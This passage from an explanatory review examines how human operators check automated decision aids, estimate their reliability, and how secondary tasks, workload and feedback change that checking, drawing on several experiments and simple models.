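| 33% | 63% → 54% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 92% | 53% → 37% |
| 46% | 85% → 65% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 87% | 81% → 66% |
| 57% | 65% → 40% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 82% | 53% → 31% |
| 67% | 65% → 44% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 75% | 66% → 55% |

Schuler compared trials with and without a check and found that students scored 3.97 fewer points on tracking when they checked. Because a correct answer earned only 5 points and an error carried no penalty, checking would be worthwhile only if the positive predictive value was both above 79% and below 21%, which is impossible. The best strategy was to check nothing, accept every "clear" answer, and accept alarms only from the two aids whose alarms were right more than half the time.

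Most groups moved in this direction. Students with the two worst alarm systems learned to ignore more alarms, and those with the two best learned to accept more of them unchecked. The exception was the group whose alarms were 46% correct, who also came to accept more alarms unchecked, although ignoring them would have been slightly better. Because their alarms were correct almost half the time, the mistake lost them only about 0.4 points per alarm, so it would have been hard to notice.

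Even at the end, students checked between 40% and 65% of alarms. Many hardly changed how often they checked. In the first quarter, 59 of the 125 students checked at least 90% of alarms, and in the last quarter 45 still did. With the aid whose alarms were 57% correct, each check lowered the score by about 1.8 points compared with accepting the alarm. Under this scoring system, the common error was therefore to check too much. People's attitudes may be part of the reason. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, which used nearly the same task and the same five levels of reliability, the participants whose trust stayed very low were the least likely to follow the aid without checking.

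The estimate of 3.97 points lost per check may be too high. Students chose when to check, so those who checked often may have been worse at tracking anyway. They also checked less as they became more practised at tracking, which would make the loss per check look larger than it was. But the loss would have to be below about 2.3 points before any of the five aids' alarms were worth checking, so a moderate error wouldn't change the conclusion. The designers had chosen the 10 and 5 points to balance the two tasks, and Schuler acknowledges that students lost more points by checking than he expected.

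Total scores rose by 40 to 50 points between the first and last quarters, out of a possible 375. Schuler attributes this to students spending more time on tracking, and the three groups with the more accurate alarms did become less accurate at detecting threats while their tracking improved. But even if each check lowered the score by 3.97 points, the drop in checking would account for only about 30% to 50% of the gain in tracking scores, depending on the group. Practice with the joystick probably accounts for much of the rest.

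Schuler also points out that the two groups closest to the best strategy had the highest scores. These groups had the least accurate alarms, but they also had an easier job. Threats appeared in only 10% or 20% of their trials, so a student who never reported anything would have been right 90% or 80% of the time. They also lost fewer points for slow reports, because they had fewer threats to report. Comparing students who used the same aid would be a better test of whether the strategy works.

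The experiment also had unusually low stakes. If students had lost 50 points for each missed threat, those with three of the five aids should have checked every "clear" answer, even at 3.97 points a check. Under the actual scoring, their best choice was to accept those answers without looking. Every student also had to do the tracking task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it reduced their checking.

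### Complacency or sensible sampling

Researchers who study cockpit automation have long argued about whether to call this behaviour complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had objected to the word in 2000. In a passage reproduced in *Complacency*, a blog post by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, they argue that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor system design.

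Both sides could accept that a busy operator looks at the automated task less often because other work needs attention. They disagree about whether the operator is looking less often than they should, and a missed error doesn't show who is right. Suppose an aid's alarms are 95% correct and each check costs 0.2, with all other values and costs at 1. The best strategy is then to accept every alarm unchecked, even though five in every 100 will be false. Anyone who investigates one of those five will find that a simple check would have caught it, but a reviewer who had made all 100 checks would have been worse off overall.

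To show that someone is complacent, a researcher therefore needs to know how often that person should check the automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to work this out for a flight simulation with one automated task. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but improved over time. They argue that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency. It is evidence against people becoming steadily more careless, but someone can improve and still check too rarely.

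Surprisingly, their model also implies that the best way to monitor is the same however reliable the automation is. Under Schuler's rule, a more reliable aid usually needs fewer checks. A person who checks a better aid less often would therefore be sensible under Schuler's rule but inefficient under the model. Researchers can't use an optimal strategy to settle the dispute until they agree on what the operator is trying to achieve.

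Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that neglecting checks is a sensible trade-off. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel. Students more prone to complacency did worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had neglected the monitoring to concentrate on tracking, they should have been better at tracking. They were also more prone to boredom, and students' complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with their scores on a third scale, which apparently measured everyday lapses of attention. But less skilled or less motivated people would also do worse at both tasks, however sensibly they divided their time.

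Other evidence suggests that reliance on automation depends more on people's circumstances than on their character. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators complied with automation more when their mental workload was higher, while their general trust in automation didn't predict how they used it. This fits the rule if the automation was usually right, since under a heavier workload, checking takes time and attention needed for other tasks. But it would also fit if the busier aviators had simply stopped paying attention.

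A better test would change the penalty for one kind of error and leave everything else alone. Suppose an aid is right about 90% of both its alarms and its clearances, and each check lowers the reviewer's score by 0.3. If each correct answer adds 1 and each error subtracts 1, the reviewer should accept both kinds of answer unchecked. If the experimenter raises the penalty for a missed target from 1 to 9, the reviewer should start checking every clearance but still accept every alarm unchecked. Someone who is weighing whether each check is worthwhile would make this selective change. Someone whose attention had lapsed might not respond at all, or might become more alert and check more answers of both kinds.

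Experimenters would also need to record where reviewers look. If a reviewer never looks at an image, either explanation is possible. But if the reviewer looks straight at a weapon for long enough to recognise it and still accepts the aid's "no target", the problem isn't how they divided their time between tasks.

Even a reviewer who weighs the risks and benefits of skipping a check may misjudge them. The Aerossurance post describes Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to replace the label "complacency" with two possible explanations. The person may not have recognised the risk, or may have recognised it and judged it acceptable. In a near miss on a British railway in 2015, a team of track workers walked back from their site after lunch without having the trains stopped. They had done the same earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be fine again. One safe walk is very weak evidence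 about a rare danger, so the team may have misjudged the risk even if they would never have knowingly accepted it.

Image reviewers can make the same mistake, and skipping checks makes it more likely. Schuler's rule counts only a check's effect on the judgment of that image, but a check also helps the reviewer learn how reliable the aid is. Without the feedback that Schuler's students received, a baggage screener who stops checking clearances will not find out if the aid starts missing more weapons. It can therefore be worth checking some images even when skipping them is better under the rule, because the reviewer can't otherwise know whether the rule's predictive values are still correct.

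## How reviewers judge reliability, and how missed errors distort the judgement

The fourth step of the usual argument is that reviewers judge an aid's reliability from what their checks turn up. The simplest way is to count. A reviewer who has checked 20 answers and found four wrong would put the aid's reliability at 80%. But few people keep a tally while they work. They may instead keep a running estimate, raising it a little after each correct answer and lowering it after each error, without remembering individual cases. Or they may hardly change the belief they started with, which perhaps came from a manufacturer's claim or other software they have used.

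These methods can lead to very different judgements. Suppose an aid gets 90 of its first 100 answers right, then gets ten wrong in a row because a new type of bag has become popular. A reviewer who counts right and wrong answers would judge it 82% reliable. A reviewer whose running estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome would go from 90% to 31%. A reviewer who trusts the manufacturer's figure of 90% would still say 90%. A second task that reduces checking could distort the first two judgements but not the third, which does not depend on checks.

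### Learning from errors that people are shown

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) tested which method best describes people. It reanalysed the judgements of 240 students in three experiments, two of them from *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022). The students used a set of rules to classify ships on a display into six types. After each choice, an aid recommended a type, which the student accepted or rejected. The screen then showed the correct answer, and the student used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. Each student did this 120 or 160 times.

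The aid's reliability changed without warning for seven of the eight groups. In the first experiment, it started at 90% or 60% and moved to 75% after 40 ships. In the second, it stayed at 75% for one group and switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two others. In the third, it started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, then returned to 90%.

On average, the students' judgements moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The aid's most recent answer also had a large effect on their judgements. Giving it so much weight was a mistake in these experiments, because each block had a fixed number of errors, so an error was less likely than usual just after another one. Outside the laboratory, giving extra weight to recent answers often makes sense, because a fault or a change in the weather may cause a run of errors.

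Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's series of judgements, with a penalty for models that had more adjustable parameters. One was a tally that started from a prior belief and gave every answer equal weight. Another was the *delta rule*, a standard model of a running estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. An answer loses half its influence after about 23 more answers at a rate of 0.03, and after one or two at a rate of 0.38.

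The best model, a *two-kernel* delta rule, combined a slow and a fast running estimate. In this model, people report the slow estimate unless the fast one differs from it by more than a threshold. A difference that large suggests that the aid has changed. The table applies the model to someone whose estimate starts at 80%, using the mean values for the group whose aid began at 60% reliability (a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.38 and a threshold of 35 points).

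| Aid's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 50% | 78% |
| Wrong | 75% | 31% | 31% |
| Right | 76% | 57% | 76% |

A single error barely changes a reviewer's judgement of the aid's reliability, but two in a row lower it sharply, and one correct answer then restores it. A reviewer who missed the second error would have continued to judge the aid about 78% reliable.

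The two-kernel rule fitted best in seven of the eight groups. It came second in the eighth, only because one student had an unusual pattern of answers. The tally did poorly because it can't give recent answers more weight. In other models, people recall one or a few past answers, or keep their estimate until they have strong evidence that it is wrong and then change it abruptly.

Students differed a great deal. One model clearly fit best for 83% of them. Among these students, one of the two delta rules fit best for between 26% and 61%, depending on the group, and the tally fit best for no more than 9%. In the group whose aid dropped only from 90% to 70%, a model with no learning fit best for 47%. Some of these students may have kept to a prior belief, and others may not have been trying to learn.

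People don't necessarily base their prior belief on what they are told. In the third experiment, the instructions described the aid as 90% reliable, but the best-fitting starting estimates averaged between 77% and 84%. The slider may have contributed, because it reset to 50% before every judgement and could have pulled answers towards the middle. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants made loan decisions with the help of recommendations. Those who had received only correct recommendations still rated the source as 86% reliable on average, compared with 83% among those who had seen it fail. Participants who saw no errors must have had some other reason for rating it below 100%, such as a belief that no adviser is perfect.

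Strickland and colleagues' students had no task besides classifying the ships. The researchers suggest that people with a heavier workload might stop tracking the aid and fall back on earlier judgements, "essentially pausing learning", or might sample the aid's performance less often or get poorer evidence from each look. The group doesn't appear to have tested these ideas by adding a second task to reliability judgements. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a later paper from the group, examines how well people detect automation failures in simulated air traffic control, which is a different task from estimating how often failures occur.

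Under the delta rule, a busy reviewer's estimate of an aid's reliability depends on how they treat the answers they miss. Suppose an aid falls from 90% to 50% reliability for 40 answers, as it did for one group in the third experiment, and a reviewer uses only a slow running estimate with a rate of 0.03. If the reviewer learns every outcome, the estimate falls to 62% on average. If they learn only half of the outcomes and pause learning for the rest, it falls to 72%. If they assume that the aid was right whenever they didn't look, it falls only to 79%. A reviewer who pauses will also be slower to notice when the aid has recovered, so pausing doesn't always make the aid look better.

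### Errors that reviewers must find for themselves

The students in the ship experiments saw the correct answer every time, but a baggage screener has to find the aid's errors. The following model, which is this reference's own, shows how imperfect checking affects the judgement. Let *r* be the aid's true reliability, *h* the chance that the reviewer spots an error when the aid is wrong, and *f* the chance that the reviewer wrongly faults a correct answer. (Here *h* and *f* describe the reviewer, not the aid.) If the reviewer judges the aid by the share of its answers that seemed right, then on average

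judged reliability = 1 − *h*(1 − *r*) − *f*·*r*

Suppose a reviewer spots 80% of an aid's errors (*h* = 0.8) and wrongly faults 10% of its correct answers (*f* = 0.1). An aid that is 75% reliable gets 25 of every 100 answers wrong, and the reviewer spots 20 of these. The reviewer also faults 7.5 of the 75 correct answers. In all, 27.5 answers seem wrong, so the reviewer judges the aid to be 72.5% reliable. By the same calculation, the reviewer judges an aid that is 55% reliable to be 58.5% reliable, and one that is 93% reliable to be 85.1% reliable.

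These judgements are too high for the poorest aid and too low for the other two, even though the reviewer is not biased for or against any of them. The 93% aid makes only seven errors in 100 answers, so the reviewer has few errors to miss but 93 correct answers to mark wrong by mistake. Mistakes in checking can therefore make people underrate a good aid.

The formula can also be written as (1 − *h*) + (*h* − *f*)*r*, so judged reliability rises by *h* − *f* points for each one-point rise in true reliability. This slope, which is a measure of resolution, is 0.7 with these values, so the reviewer judges the 38-point gap between the best and worst aids to be about 27 points.

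A second task could change the judgement by reducing the number of checks or by making them worse. The table compares these effects, again starting from *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1.

| What the reviewer does | 55% aid | 75% aid | 93% aid | Mean judgement | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every answer | 58.5% | 72.5% | 85.1% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Checks half, and counts the rest as correct | 79% | 86% | 93% | 86% | 0.35 |
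| Checks half, and leaves out the rest | 58.5% | 72.5% | 85.1% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Checks every answer poorly (*h* = 0.6, *f* = 0.2) | 62% | 70% | 77% | 70% | 0.40 |

Counting unchecked answers as correct and checking poorly both flatten the slope, so the reviewer becomes worse at telling good aids from bad ones. But counting unchecked answers as correct raises the mean judgement by 14 points, while checking poorly lowers it by about 2. If a second task made one reviewer in seven skip half the checks and the other six check poorly, the group's mean would stay at 72%. An experimenter who looked only at the mean would conclude that the second task had no effect, although every reviewer had become much worse at distinguishing the aids.

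Testing a single aid could also mislead the experimenter. With the 55% aid, both changes raise the judgement. With the 93% aid, skipping checks makes the judgement more accurate, because a reviewer who assumes the aid is right is usually correct. A reviewer who hardly looked at the images could appear better calibrated than one who checked them all.

Leaving out unchecked answers adds no bias if the reviewer picks the checks at random, but a reviewer might instead judge those answers by a prior belief. If they assume that 80% of the unchecked answers were correct, the three judgements become 69%, 76% and 83%. The slope again falls to 0.35, but the mean rises only to 76%. An experimenter therefore can't predict the direction of the change from the number of prevented checks alone.

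Poor checks can also raise the mean. If hurrying makes the reviewer miss more errors (*h* = 0.6) but not mark more correct answers as wrong (*f* = 0.1), all three judgements rise, to 67.5%, 77.5% and 86.5%. The mean falls only if hurrying also makes the reviewer mark enough correct answers as wrong.

This can easily happen in baggage screening, because overlooking a weapon can have either effect. If the aid also missed the weapon, the screener doesn't notice the aid's error. If the aid raised an alarm, the screener thinks the alarm is false. In the 1,000-bag example, the aid flagged 140 of the 200 bags with weapons and missed 60. Suppose a screener checks every bag and never sees a weapon that isn't there. If they find 80% of the weapons, they will judge the aid about 68% reliable. If a second task reduces their detection rate to 50%, they will judge it 66% reliable. The aid looks slightly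 worse because it correctly flagged most of the weapons the screener overlooks.

The model leaves out some of what people do. Under the model, if a reviewer checks everything and accepts every answer that seems right, their agreement rate will equal the reliability they judge the aid to have. Chavaillaz and colleagues' students accepted more than 80% of the better aid's answers but put its reliability at about 71%. They may have accepted some answers they doubted, started with a low opinion of the aid, or given its errors more weight than its successes. A second task could also affect each of these without changing how reviewers check the answers.

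### Judging from only a few checks

The precision lost with fewer checks is small over hundreds of answers but large in a short block. Suppose an aid gives 16 answers, seven of them wrong, so that it is right 56% of the time. A reviewer who checks all 16 perfectly will know this exactly. One who has time for only eight, chosen at random, will find three or four errors on average but could easily find two or five. The standard error of their estimate, which measures its typical distance from the true figure, is

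√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)]

where *p* is the share of wrong answers (7/16), *n* is the number of checks (8) and *N* is the number of answers (16). This comes to about 13 percentage points. With 12 checks it would be 7 points, and with four it would be 22.

About three in ten reviewers who checked eight answers would find either two or fewer errors or five or more. They would judge the aid at least 75% or at most 38% reliable, even though they had made no mistakes. In a block this short, losing half the checks can make a mediocre aid look good or useless.

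Averaging a group's judgements hides most of this loss of precision. If 30 reviewers each checked a different random eight of the 16 answers, the standard error of their mean would be only about 2 points. To detect the loss, an experimenter would have to compare how widely the judgements varied with and without the second task, or how far each reviewer's judgements were from the true values.

Sampling error also makes it hard to notice that an aid has become worse. If its reliability falls from 75% to 70%, it makes on average only one more error in every 20 answers, and chance alone could easily produce that. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment from 2026 in which 60 people had to report when an aid had become less reliable. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points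 without warning. People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had seen more answers, as sampling theory predicts.

Participants needed a larger loss of accuracy before they reported a failure in an aid that was right 90% of the time than in one that was right 75% of the time. Sampling error can't explain this, because the share of correct answers varies less by chance with the 90% aid, so a given loss should be easier to detect. The participants may have made allowances for an aid that had done well. Or they may have reported a failure once they had seen a certain number of errors, which would happen sooner with the 75% aid whether or not it had got worse. In either case, a reviewer with a second task who sees only half the answers would probably take longer to notice that a good aid had got worse.

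### Feedback after every trial

Experiments that give feedback after every trial can't test whether fewer checks lead to worse judgements, because even participants who never check are told whether each of the aid's answers was right. In the model, this feedback sets *h* to 1 and *f* to 0 for every answer, checked or not. A second task could then distort the judgement only in some other way, such as by leaving participants too busy to take in or remember the feedback.

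Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang relied on this kind of knowledge in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They used data from Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues' 2017 experiment, reported in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*. The 39 participants did much the same steering and photograph tasks as in Du and colleagues' experiment, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated reliability, trust and confidence after each of 100 trials.

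Guo and Yang modelled the trust ratings, not the reliability ratings. Their model gives each person a prior belief and then adds weighted counts of the aid's successes and failures:

predicted trust = (*α*₀ + *w*ₛ × successes) / (*α*₀ + *w*ₛ × successes + *β*₀ + *w*_f × failures)

Here *α*₀ and *β*₀ are the person's initial positive and negative views of automation, and *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the weights they give a success and a failure. If the weights are equal, trust approaches the aid's true reliability as the trials go on. Most participants gave failures more weight. If a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust in aids that are 70%, 80% and 90% reliable settles at 54%, 67% and 82%. A reviewer with these weights would rate all three aids too low but exaggerate the differences between them, whereas missed errors shrink them.

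The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The predictions were helped by using each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. When the model received only every 25th rating, the error rose to 0.085.

Guo and Yang's weighted tally did well, whereas Strickland and colleagues found that a tally did badly. The drones' reliability was constant, so old and new answers were equally informative, while the ship classifier's reliability usually changed. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the two-kernel rule also beat the tally in the group whose ship classifier stayed at 75%. Guo and Yang's model could also give failures more weight than successes, and they didn't compare it with a two-kernel rule. Their result therefore isn't good evidence that people judge an aid by counting.

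Guo and Yang's model assumes that people learn the outcome immediately, which they list as a limitation. Without feedback, the formula would have to count the successes and failures that the person noticed, and these counts might differ greatly from the true ones. A second task could change the noticed counts even if the person's prior belief and weights stayed the same.

Even when people know the aid's record, they can differ widely in how much they trust it. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Hyesun Chung and Yang fitted the same model to 130 people who did a similar drone task with feedback after every trial. Trust changed roughly as the model predicted in 91 people, swung widely in 14, and stayed very low throughout in 25, whom the researchers call disbelievers.

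The mean values for the 91 typical participants imply an initial trust of 64%. This prior belief was so strong that 100 trials with an aid that was right 66% of the time would raise trust only to 66%. The mean values for the disbelievers imply an initial trust of 18%, and a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success. After the same 100 trials, their trust would fall to about 15%. These figures come from averages of individual fits, so they may not describe any one person, but they show that the aid's record may have little effect on how much people trust it.

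The disbelievers looked at the photographs on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the typical group. Both groups received full feedback, so the disbelievers' low trust can't be due to finding errors that the others missed. Their distrust more likely led them to check, especially as they had expected less of automation before the experiment. Researchers who find that people who check more trust an aid less therefore can't assume that the errors found by checking caused the distrust. However, the ratings measured trust, not perceived reliability, so some disbelievers may have known that the aid was right about two thirds of the time.

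An error that reviewers catch may also affect them differently from one they miss. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people studied 150 pictures and then tried to pick the one they had seen before from each of 40 pairs. They chose once on their own, received a recommendation from an image-recognition aid, and chose again. The screen then showed whether their final choice was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right, because there were only two options. Participants' trust in the aid fell more after it failed than it rose after it succeeded, and it fell most when their final answer was also wrong.

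If the same is true of a reviewer with a second task, the effect of missed errors will depend on whether the reviewer gets feedback. A reviewer who learns from feedback that the aid was wrong and the error got through may lose more trust in the aid than if they had caught the error. Without feedback, the reviewer never learns of the error, and the aid seems more reliable than it is.

Real reviewers may get feedback on only some of their decisions. In the 1,000-bag example, a screener might send every flagged bag for a hand search and hear the result, but hear nothing about the bags the aid cleared. If they assume all the cleared bags were safe, they will estimate the aid's reliability at 76%. This estimate doesn't depend on looking at the images, so a second task wouldn't change it as long as the screener still heard the search results.

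## Experiments comparing one task with two

According to the usual argument, a second task should make reviewers worse at judging an aid's reliability. Testing this directly requires giving people the same aid with and without a second task, and asking in both conditions how reliable it is. Two experiments did this, one with a simulated search for insurgents and one with X-ray images of bags. Other researchers varied the amount of extra work, the length of the session or the time allowed for each image. Their results are more about checking the aid and agreeing with it than about judging its reliability.

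### A radio task during a search for insurgents

In the insurgent search, 48 adults aged 18 to 59 watched video from a simulated ground robot driving along a fixed route. An aid showed the people along the route on a map and labelled each as an insurgent or not, and participants pressed "Accept" or "Reject". The aid made one, four or seven errors, depending on the group. The researchers report these error counts as reliabilities of 93%, 75% and 55%, which imply about 16 labels in each run.

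Every participant did the search once on its own and once with a radio task, and the order varied between people. For the radio task, they listened for commands to the call sign "Arrow" and pressed the button with the matching colour and number on a touch screen. The researchers paused the search three times to ask participants about their workload, their trust and the aid's reliability.

On average, participants rated the three aids as 84%, 64% and 60% reliable, which was about 10 points too low for the two better aids and about 5 points too high for the worst. The difference between their ratings of the 75% and 55% aids was not statistically significant. With its starting values, the previous section's model of imperfect checking gives 85%, 72.5% and 58.5%, which is close to the ratings for the best and worst aids but not the middle one.

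The researchers reported that the radio task had no effect on these judgements. It increased agreement only with the least reliable aid. Participants agreed with that aid an average of 7.41 times when they did only the search task and 8.45 times when they also did the radio task. The researchers suggest that people doing both tasks lacked the mental resources to deal with the aid properly, and so agreed with it more even though they considered it no more reliable.

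Two or three skipped checks per person would be enough to produce this rise. Suppose that reviewers always judge a label correctly when they check it and accept it when they don't. Skipping a check then adds an agreement only if the label is wrong, as 7 of the 16 labels from the least reliable aid were. Skipping 2.4 checks would add about one agreement with that aid, but only 0.6 with the 75% aid and 0.15 with the 93% aid. The radio task may therefore have reduced checking equally in all three groups and raised agreement noticeably only where the aid made many errors.

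Participants may have been right to accept more labels when they had the radio task. A perfect reviewer would have accepted nine of the 16, and participants came closer to that number with the second task than without it. The count doesn't show whether the additional labels they accepted were correct. Search performance didn't change significantly, but one more wrong label in 16 would have been easy to miss.

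The experiment may have found no effect on judgements because the radio task was light. It raised mean workload only from 26 to 29 on a 100-point scale, a much smaller rise than driving a robot caused in Chen and Terrence's gunnery experiment. Participants heard the radio commands, so they could keep watching the video while they listened. The researchers thought that harder or longer tasks might have produced larger effects. If the radio took little attention away from checking, the experiment couldn't test what happens to judgements when a second task takes a lot.

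The sample was also small. The main analyses have 33 error degrees of freedom, which with three groups implies 36 participants, or about 12 for each aid. Judgements within a group had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If each person's judgements in the two conditions correlated at 0.5, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 4 points across all 36 people. Within one group, the change would have had to be about 8 points to have the same chance of being detected. If participants with the worst aid had skipped 2.4 checks and assumed that the aid was right each time, their judgements would have risen by 6 or 7 points, and the experiment would probably have missed it. We therefore can't conclude that the radio task changed what people did without changing what they believed.

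A loss of resolution would have been even harder to detect. By the same calculation, the gap between the ratings of the best and worst aids would have had to shrink by about 11 points for the loss to be detectable. In the previous section's model, the gap shrinks by about that much when people check every answer poorly.

Using the same people in both conditions removes some of the differences between individuals, but by the second run participants had already formed an opinion of the aid. Suppose the radio task raises a person's judgement by 10 points, but in the second run everyone reports a figure halfway between their earlier judgement and the one they would otherwise have made. The measured difference would then be only 5 points, whichever condition came first. Varying the order prevents practice from favouring one condition, but it doesn't remove this carry-over.

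### Counting words or sounds while screening bags

Phillips and Madhavan, in *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, compared four second tasks. On the first day, 81 students worked without an aid, looking for knives in 100 X-ray images of bags. On the second day, they had an aid that was right 70% of the time, and screened 200 bags with a second task and 200 without one. One bag in five contained a knife.

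For the second task, students listened to a song or read a text beside the X-ray image. Some counted the word "me", and others counted a particular sound in the song or a particular symbol in the text. Phillips and Madhavan based these combinations on Wickens's theory of multiple resources. They expected a visual task to interfere with the search more than an auditory one, and a word-counting task to interfere with reading the aid's written messages.

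The students estimated the aid's reliability separately for bags with and without a knife. For bags with a knife, the mean estimate rose only from 55% to 57% when the second task was visual, but fell from 57% to 50% when it was auditory. The difference between these changes was just significant (*p* = .043). For bags without a knife, the second task had no significant effect.

The task that competed for the students' eyes had little effect on their estimates, while the one that let them keep looking at the bags lowered their estimates. One would expect the opposite if judgements got worse because people looked at the images less. Phillips and Madhavan treat the rise in estimates with a visual task as a sign of interference, but it was only 1.6 points, and each mean had a standard error of more than 3.5 points.

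It is also unclear whether the fall made the judgements more or less accurate, because students could have understood "reliability when the target was present" in two ways. It could mean how often the aid detects a knife when there is one. If the aid was equally accurate on both kinds of bag, that figure was 70%, and the estimates of students with an auditory task went from 13 points too low to 20. But some students may have taken the question to mean how often the aid was right when it reported a knife. Since only one bag in five had a knife, that figure was about 37%, as in the 1,000-bag example, and the same estimates went from 20 points too high to 13.

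The table shows the mean agreement without and with the second task.

| Second task | "Target present" answers accepted | "Target absent" answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a word in songs | 74% → 70% | 70% → 67% |
| Counting a sound in songs | 65% → 72% | 70% → 70% |
| Counting a word in text | 58% → 65% | 66% → 68% |
| Counting a symbol in text | 66% → 68% | 69% → 69% |

Averaged over the four groups, acceptance of alarms rose from 66% to 69%, and acceptance of "target absent" answers stayed at 68% to 69%. Phillips and Madhavan focus on the differences between the groups, but the tests of whether the effect depended on the combination of task features gave *p*-values of .054 for alarms and .062 for "target absent" answers. Both are just above the usual threshold of .05, although Phillips and Madhavan call the result for alarms significant.

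Phillips and Madhavan ran many tests, which weakens these results. For each of seven measures, the second task could have had an overall effect, or an effect that depended on whether it was visual or auditory, on what students counted, or on both. That makes 28 tests, of which one or two would fall below .05 by chance even if the second task did nothing. The paper reports four results below .05, which are for the estimate for bags with a knife, trust, and two ratings of confidence. On a five-point scale, students' confidence when they agreed with the aid fell from 2.45 to 2.35. When they disagreed, it fell from 2.20 to 2.04 with a visual task but did not fall with an auditory one.

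The order of events in each trial further limits what we can learn about checking from the experiment. The X-ray image stayed on the screen for three seconds and then disappeared. The aid's message appeared only at the end of the trial, just before the student answered. Students therefore couldn't look at the bag again after reading "target present" and could only compare the message with what they remembered. A second task could make them search the image less well, or lead them to ignore it and wait for the aid, but it couldn't stop them from following up a doubtful answer, because the image was already gone. In the insurgent search, by contrast, the video and the aid's labels were on the screen together.

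The program also gave the students feedback. If the feedback showed whether each bag had contained a knife, their estimates needn't have depended on their own searches. The listening task could still have made them forget some of the feedback, which could explain why it changed their estimates. But this explanation came after the result and would need its own test.

### More side work for people with several tasks

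Jinchao Lin and colleagues made a larger change in workload, although none of their participants did the review task alone. In their experiment, described in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017), 101 students supervised four simulated drones for an hour. Two of their tasks involved reviewing images. In one, they counted diamonds among about 20 green symbols, and an aid highlighted one of eight possible totals. In the other, they judged whether an aid had correctly marked the hostile tanks in a blurred picture. Hostile and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. Both aids were right 80% of the time. The students had 30 seconds for each diamond image and 20 for each tank picture.

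Every student received the same number of images. Half of the students also received 102 side events in the hour, such as status lights, radio messages and pairs of digits to compare, while the other half received 820. Both totals include chat messages that needed no reply. The additional events raised mean workload from 46 to 57, a much larger increase than in the insurgent search.

The simulator recorded which images the students never opened, which is a direct but crude measure of how much they checked. Averaged over the two review tasks, the number of unopened images rose from 3.9 with few side events to 8.4 with many. The increase was larger for the tanks, where busy students left 12 images unopened. Accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. A student who accepted every answer in time would have scored about 80%, so the busier group did slightly worse than the aid alone would have.

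This is good evidence for the third step of the usual argument, that reviewers check less when they have more other work to do. But the students' agreement with the aid fell from 75% to 70% on the tank pictures and hardly changed on the diamonds. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had expected busy people to save effort by following a fairly reliable aid more often, but found the opposite tendency.

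Part of the fall in agreement may come from the scoring. For half of the students, an answer took effect only if they confirmed it, and an image that timed out counted as not following the aid. Suppose a student has 60 tank images and accepts the aid's answer on 80% of those they open. If they open 54, their agreement score is 72%. If extra work means they open only 48, the score falls to 64%, even though they treat the opened images the same way.

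For the other students, the system carried out the aid's recommendation unless they overrode it in time, so leaving a picture unopened had the same result as accepting the recommendation without looking. Agreement was about 3 percentage points higher under this arrangement (76% against 73%). Comparing agreement across experiments therefore requires knowing what happens to recommendations that reviewers ignore.

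The scoring doesn't explain all the results, however. Among students with many side events, those who described themselves as more conscientious agreed less with the aid on both review tasks (correlations of −0.37 for tanks and −0.35 for diamonds). They also left fewer tank pictures unopened, which by itself would have raised their agreement scores under the first arrangement, so they must have overridden the aid more often. Among students with few side events, these correlations were close to zero. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that conscientious people take charge when under pressure.

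Overriding the aid did not make conscientious students with many side events more accurate. They were slightly less accurate than the others, though the correlations were not significant. Their hurried checks may have been less reliable than the aid, in which case overriding it lowered their accuracy.

### Agreement over two hours

A later experiment with the same simulator tested whether agreement changes as people tire. Over two hours, 131 students reviewed 60 diamond images and 60 tank images while other tasks arrived at a slow rate. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 86.7% for others. Students had to confirm each answer before time ran out.

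On the tank pictures, students agreed with the aid less as the session went on, and agreement fell more with the less reliable aid. The researchers had expected tired students to follow the aid more to save effort. Agreement showed no clear trend on the diamonds. Relative to the aid's accuracy, students accepted too many of its answers about the tanks at first and too few by the end.

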